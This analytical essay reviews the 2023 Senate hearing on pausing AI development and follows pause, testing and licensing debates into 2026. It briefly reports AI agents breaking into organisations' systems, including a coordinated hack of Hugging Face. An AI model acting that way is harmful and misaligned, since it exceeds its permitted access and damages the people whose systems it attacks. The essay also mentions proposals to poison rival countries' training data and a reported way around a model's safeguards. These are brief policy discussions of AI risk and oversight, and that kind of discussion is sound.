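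Rosen still wanted both guardrails and benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities). Dan Tadross of Scale AI told her that models "cheat" on public benchmarks because they were trained on the questions. His company was building new tests for the Pentagon and keeping them out of the training data. Like Sankar, Tadross wanted the military to learn by experimenting, but he specified "low-risk environments", a limit Sankar had not set.

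In 2023 Sankar described AI as "tools, not agents", though he expected agents to come. By 2025 Tadross was promoting "agentic warfare", in which AI agents do much of a headquarters' routine staff work while people supervise.

Lospinoso's complaint about data still largely applied. Tadross said that nearly all of the government's data went unused, and that the military wiped or stored away the hard drives after its exercises. He said the committee had tried in several defence authorisation acts to make the Pentagon prepare its data for AI, and that it still needed to do more.

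### Licensing and testing in late 2026

The Trump administration had dropped Biden's reporting rule, but in 2026 it moved towards testing models before their release. In May, after Anthropic developed its powerful Mythos model, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said models should come out "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). Such a requirement would be close to the licensing Matheny proposed.

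The executive order Trump signed on 2 June was milder. It asked developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* calls the approach laissez-faire and notes that the administration softened an earlier draft. Lau and colleagues consider the order a greater intervention than any before it, but that is hard to accept because Biden's reporting rule was compulsory.

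About two weeks later, the administration went further than its order and imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in real time, so it withdrew both models everywhere. While the controls were in place, the government also persuaded OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 models to customers vetted by the White House. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

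The government had begun to decide who could use a new model, but without the published rules that a licensing regime would have. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". Without knowing the requirements, a company cannot prepare for a test, and outsiders cannot judge whether the test is fair or would catch a dangerous model.

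Military use of AI moved in the direction Sankar had wanted. In another memorandum that June, Trump told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful uses of their products. He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its policy on autonomous weapons, including its requirements for human judgement before the use of lethal force.

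Members of Congress have since tried to write model testing into law. A House draft from June would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits twice a year and report serious incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also wanted the government to be able to stop unsafe releases. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that includes a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

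By early December there were three more ambitious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to what Matheny described, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think the act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Congress has not passed any of the three.

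## The argument against a pause and the replies to it

When Rounds asked the witnesses about a pause at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Matheny doubted that anyone could verify one or that democracies would use the time well. Sankar feared losing an advantage to China, which was placing political limits on its AI. Lospinoso said that adversaries would keep developing AI, that America would give up its leadership on ethics and norms, and that a pause would "enfeeble" the AI industry.

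### Whether rivals would have pulled ahead

Rounds feared that near-peer competitors would "leap ahead" during a pause. The letter's signatories had asked for a pause that included all key actors, so he was assuming that some of those actors would refuse. Pause supporters have objected to this assumption. In a comment on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of them complained that the post assumed without argument that international arms control would fail. Another commenter pointed out that the leaders of the United States, Israel, China and Russia all speak of AI as a technology they must have.

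Even if China had refused to pause, six months was probably too short for its companies to overtake American ones in 2023. Baidu's chatbot Ernie disappointed many people in March, and the first Chinese models to match GPT-4 on common tests came in 2024. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) that Chinese developers depended heavily on American research. If so, an American pause would also have given them less to copy.

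Rounds's argument is stronger today. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If the United States alone paused for six months, it could lose most of that lead.

Two of the witnesses also wanted to slow China down. Matheny told Senator Peters that the United States should look for ways to "slow down progress elsewhere", such as poisoning the data that other countries' models learn from. Lospinoso suggested similar attacks on China's surveillance systems. Neither man mentioned that these methods, if they worked, would lengthen the American lead and make a pause less risky. These methods would also make it harder to negotiate a joint pause with China.

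Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, called the competition a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because everybody would lose if anybody lost control of a sufficiently advanced AI. His reply depends on how likely such a loss of control is. If it is likely, there is little benefit in being ahead, but people who consider it science fiction will see no reason to stop.

After the three answers, Rounds asked whether dozens of countries had already put AI into weapons on the battlefield. He cited the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, in which he said loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target and crash into it) had chosen targets with no human involved. All three witnesses agreed. The example is weaker than their agreement suggests, because an operator normally guides the best-known of these weapons, the Israeli-made Harop, and can call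 off its attack. It also had little to do with the letter, since such drones don't need a model more powerful than GPT-4.

### Whether anyone could have checked

Matheny had a better objection when he called a verifiable international agreement "close to impossible". If each side suspects the other of training in secret, neither has much reason to stop.

Researchers had begun to work on this problem before the hearing. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit published *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which describes how inspectors could check whether developers were following rules on large training runs. Few companies can make the chips that such runs need, so governments could track who owns the chips. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the run. Inspectors would examine a sample of the chips and check that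 the snapshots matched the record. A developer would have to keep many chips away from the inspectors to hide a large run.

RAND, which Matheny led when he testified, later published a more hopeful assessment than his. Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways. These include security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. But many of the technologies they describe have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

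Matheny was therefore right about the six-month pause proposed in 2023, which would have ended before anyone could install such a system. His answer is less convincing as an objection to a later, longer agreement. He was also answering a question about AI development in general, which is much harder to monitor than the few very large training runs the letter covered. His own plan to make companies report large computing clusters and training runs would have given inspectors some of the information they needed.

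Each side of an agreement only needs to detect serious violations early enough to respond. Detection will get harder as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips, so any limit on the size of training runs would have to fall over time.

### What six months could have changed

Sankar implied that a pause would achieve nothing when he asked about "five months and 29 days", and Matheny also found it unclear how anyone would use the time. The Future of Life Institute had published an answer in its policy paper a week earlier, but neither man discussed the paper's recommendations. Most of them expanded on measures in the pause letter, such as audits and liability for harm, and the paper also added steps against leaked models.

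After his question, Sankar claimed that AI researchers were now making breakthroughs every two days, which would amount to about 90 in six months. This seems to contradict the suggestion that six months would change nothing, but he may have meant that rivals could build a great deal in that time while Congress and the safety researchers would get little done.

On that reading, his position is consistent, but it also supports slowing down. If the technology advances much faster than people can make rules for it, the rules will fall further behind each year. Manchin had just asked the witnesses for proposals within 60 days, so he evidently thought people could do something useful in less than six months.

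Events over the following months support him. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In September Anthropic published a policy requiring stricter safeguards for more capable models. Biden signed his executive order on 30 October, and Britain opened an international summit on AI safety two days later. All this happened without a pause, so it counts against the letter as well as against Sankar. A pause might have led to stricter rules or removed the pressure to write any.

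A pause would also have interrupted less work than the senators seemed to imagine. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said a few days before the hearing that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in the six months after the hearing. A pause would have affected Google more, because it was training its Gemini models that spring.

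### Training new models and using old ones

Sankar mainly called for soldiers to use AI, and the letter's proposed pause on training would not have prevented that. He told Peters that people paid a lot of attention to building models and infrastructure, but that the slowest part was "getting busy using it".

For example, GPT-4 already existed when Sankar complained that classified networks lacked language models. No pause was in effect, yet his own company took another 19 months to announce a product for secret networks.

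Soldiers might still have waited about six months longer for better commercial models. That delay is a real drawback, but a much smaller one than stopping AI development altogether.

### Whose AI becomes the standard

Sankar thought the "bigger consequence" of a pause might be political. He said China had already required generative models to display "socialist characteristics" and had barred them from enabling the overthrow of the state. He argued that it would be highly problematic if such AI became the world's standard. Fox News led its report of the hearing with this argument.

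He described the Chinese rules fairly accurately. The Cyberspace Administration of China had published a draft on 11 April, eight days before the hearing. The draft required AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values" and prohibited content that subverted state power. The final rules, which took effect on 15 August, kept both provisions.

But the rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China. The final version expressly exempts companies and researchers that don't offer their technology to that public, so a Chinese company may sell a less restricted model abroad. The draft also required a security assessment before a product's release. China was willing to hold back its own companies for political reasons, which doesn't fit well with the claim that it would never slow down.

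Sankar's worry has still partly come true. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek release many of their models openly, and some of these avoid subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre even when users run them on their own computers. In 2025 Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them.

This happened even though America never paused. Chinese models spread because they were good, cheap and free to download, while the leading American companies kept their best models closed. Users can also remove some of the models' political limits. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on censored topics. If Washington wants the world to build on American AI, the price and openness of American models probably matter more than six months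 of training.

Matheny and Lospinoso also argued that democracies should lead on norms. Lospinoso thought America could do so only by continuing to develop AI. Matheny added that guardrails would help win friends and allies. His argument is more compatible with a delay, since a country can also lead by showing others how to test a model before release.

### Stolen models

When Senator Schmitt asked what kept him up at night, Matheny returned to his fear that AI models would be stolen. He said the "strongest argument for a pause" was that American labs needed to improve their cybersecurity first.

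This makes competition with China a reason for a pause. If Chinese spies can copy American models, training a better model only gives them a better one to steal. A pause would not protect existing models, but it would give the labs time to secure the next ones.

The danger was real. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company built its models. OpenAI's executives told their staff in April 2023, the month of the hearing, but not the public.

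However, six months would not have been enough. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 kinds of attack and concluded that labs could not yet protect a model against the most capable states. That finding is a reason to make security a condition for training the next model, rather than to pause until a fixed date. None of the senators followed up on Matheny's remark. Schmitt later told the witnesses that there was "not going to be a pause" and that America could only choose whether to lead.

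### Slowing down returns in 2026

Schmitt was right about 2023. According to Fox News, Washington had largely ignored the idea of a pause, and the senators and witnesses were more interested in regulation. The idea came back in 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In a September broadcast, the public television station TPT described hundreds of agents working together to hack Hugging Face. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post from that period, calls this hack the key incident and considers a pause or slowdown fairly likely. Its author had favoured a pause but became warier of one after talking to another AI researcher.

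On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call.

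Amodei set out the details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, places evaluators inside the labs, and lets the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The 2023 letter's signatories wanted a single pause of at least six months on all training beyond GPT-4. Amodei wants a shorter wait at a particular point, required by law instead of promised voluntarily. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were not among the letter's prominent signatories, but all three supported slowing down in 2026.

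The newer proposals address some of the objections from the hearing. Amodei has said what should happen during the wait, and the employees who requested tools accept that an international slowdown needs technology that is not ready. One wait of 60 to 90 days is a third to a half of the 2023 pause, but a lab that built two much stronger models a year would wait four to six months in total. Rival labs in China could still use that time to catch up if they did not wait as well.

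Amodei has also long supported strict controls on chip exports to China. If the controls preserve the American lead, the United States can use some of that lead time for safety work. If they fail, a slowdown that binds only American companies becomes much riskier.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable because a large lab can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. But it doesn't explain every supporter's position. TPT noted that one critic had left his AI company and had nothing obvious to gain from regulation.

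### What Sankar and Karp say now

Sankar's best-known remark on the subject from 2026 concerned electricity supply and local opposition to data centres, not a training pause. At a Palantir event in late July, he told Fox News Digital that the only threat to AI making America prosperous was "suicide, not homicide". *Palantir CTO says the power grid is a bigger AI threat* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reposts the interview. Lawmakers in several states had proposed restrictions or moratoriums on new data centres.

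In the same interview he said "the AI we have is powerful enough" to have created more prosperity already. He blamed a lack of national will to spread AI through the economy, and he warned against "pining away for a machine god". This is close to what he told Peters in 2023. The argument also weakens his case against a pause, because a country that has barely used its existing models can more easily wait for the next ones. He could reply that this holds for factories but not for armed forces, which have to face an enemy's newest AI.

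By the autumn, Sankar was attacking people who wanted to slow AI development. In September he dismissed predictions of an AI catastrophe as a Silicon Valley fantasy, according to Bolt (2026), in *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy*. On CBS in October he blamed much of the fear on effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and often treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. He called it a "doomsday cult" and claimed that most of America's roughly 2,000 AI researchers shared its worldview. When the researcher Jacob Coxon's estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI will end humanity came up, Sankar called it theological, not scientific, Stan reports.

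In 2023 Sankar accepted regulation and did not tell the senators that fears about AI were irrational. He still wants speed and wider use of AI, but he now focuses more on his opponents' motives.

He has a point about the 10 percent, which is a judgement because nobody can derive such a number from past cases. But a confident belief that the danger is negligible is also a judgement. Concern about extinction also extends beyond one movement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

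In June 2023 Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told BBC Radio that the people who wanted a pause had no products of their own, according to Timesnews (2023). This was not quite true even then, as the head of Stability AI had signed the letter calling for a pause, and it doesn't apply to Amodei, Altman and Hassabis. The next month Karp wrote that hesitation over military AI "will be punished", as Fortune (2023) reported.

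In March 2026, however, Karp said he would be "very in favor of pausing this technology completely" if America had no adversaries. The earliest known version is a social media post that gentic.news' *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026) quoted on 13 March. The remark probably comes from his CNBC interview the day before, although Gizmodo's account of the interview, *Palantir CEO Insists He Doesn’t Support Regime Change Wars*, does not include it. A Sina Finance post, *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (2026), repeated the remark in September without a source, which made it look like a reply to Amodei. That month, Karp instead said that falling behind in AI may be a greater danger to countries than the technology's possible harms, according to IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026).

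Karp concedes more to pause supporters than Sankar does. If adversaries are the only reason not to pause, an agreement that bound them and that inspectors could verify would remove that reason. Karp then disagrees with pause supporters mostly about whether such an agreement is possible, which is the issue Matheny raised in 2023.

Some of the people Sankar criticises hold a similar view. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in effective altruism who is married to Anthropic's president, writes in *We're Not Ready* (October 2023) that he usually expects technological progress to be good and worries about it to be overblown, but he makes an exception for AI. If it were up to him, the whole world would pause, though he was less sure about a pause that only some countries or companies joined.
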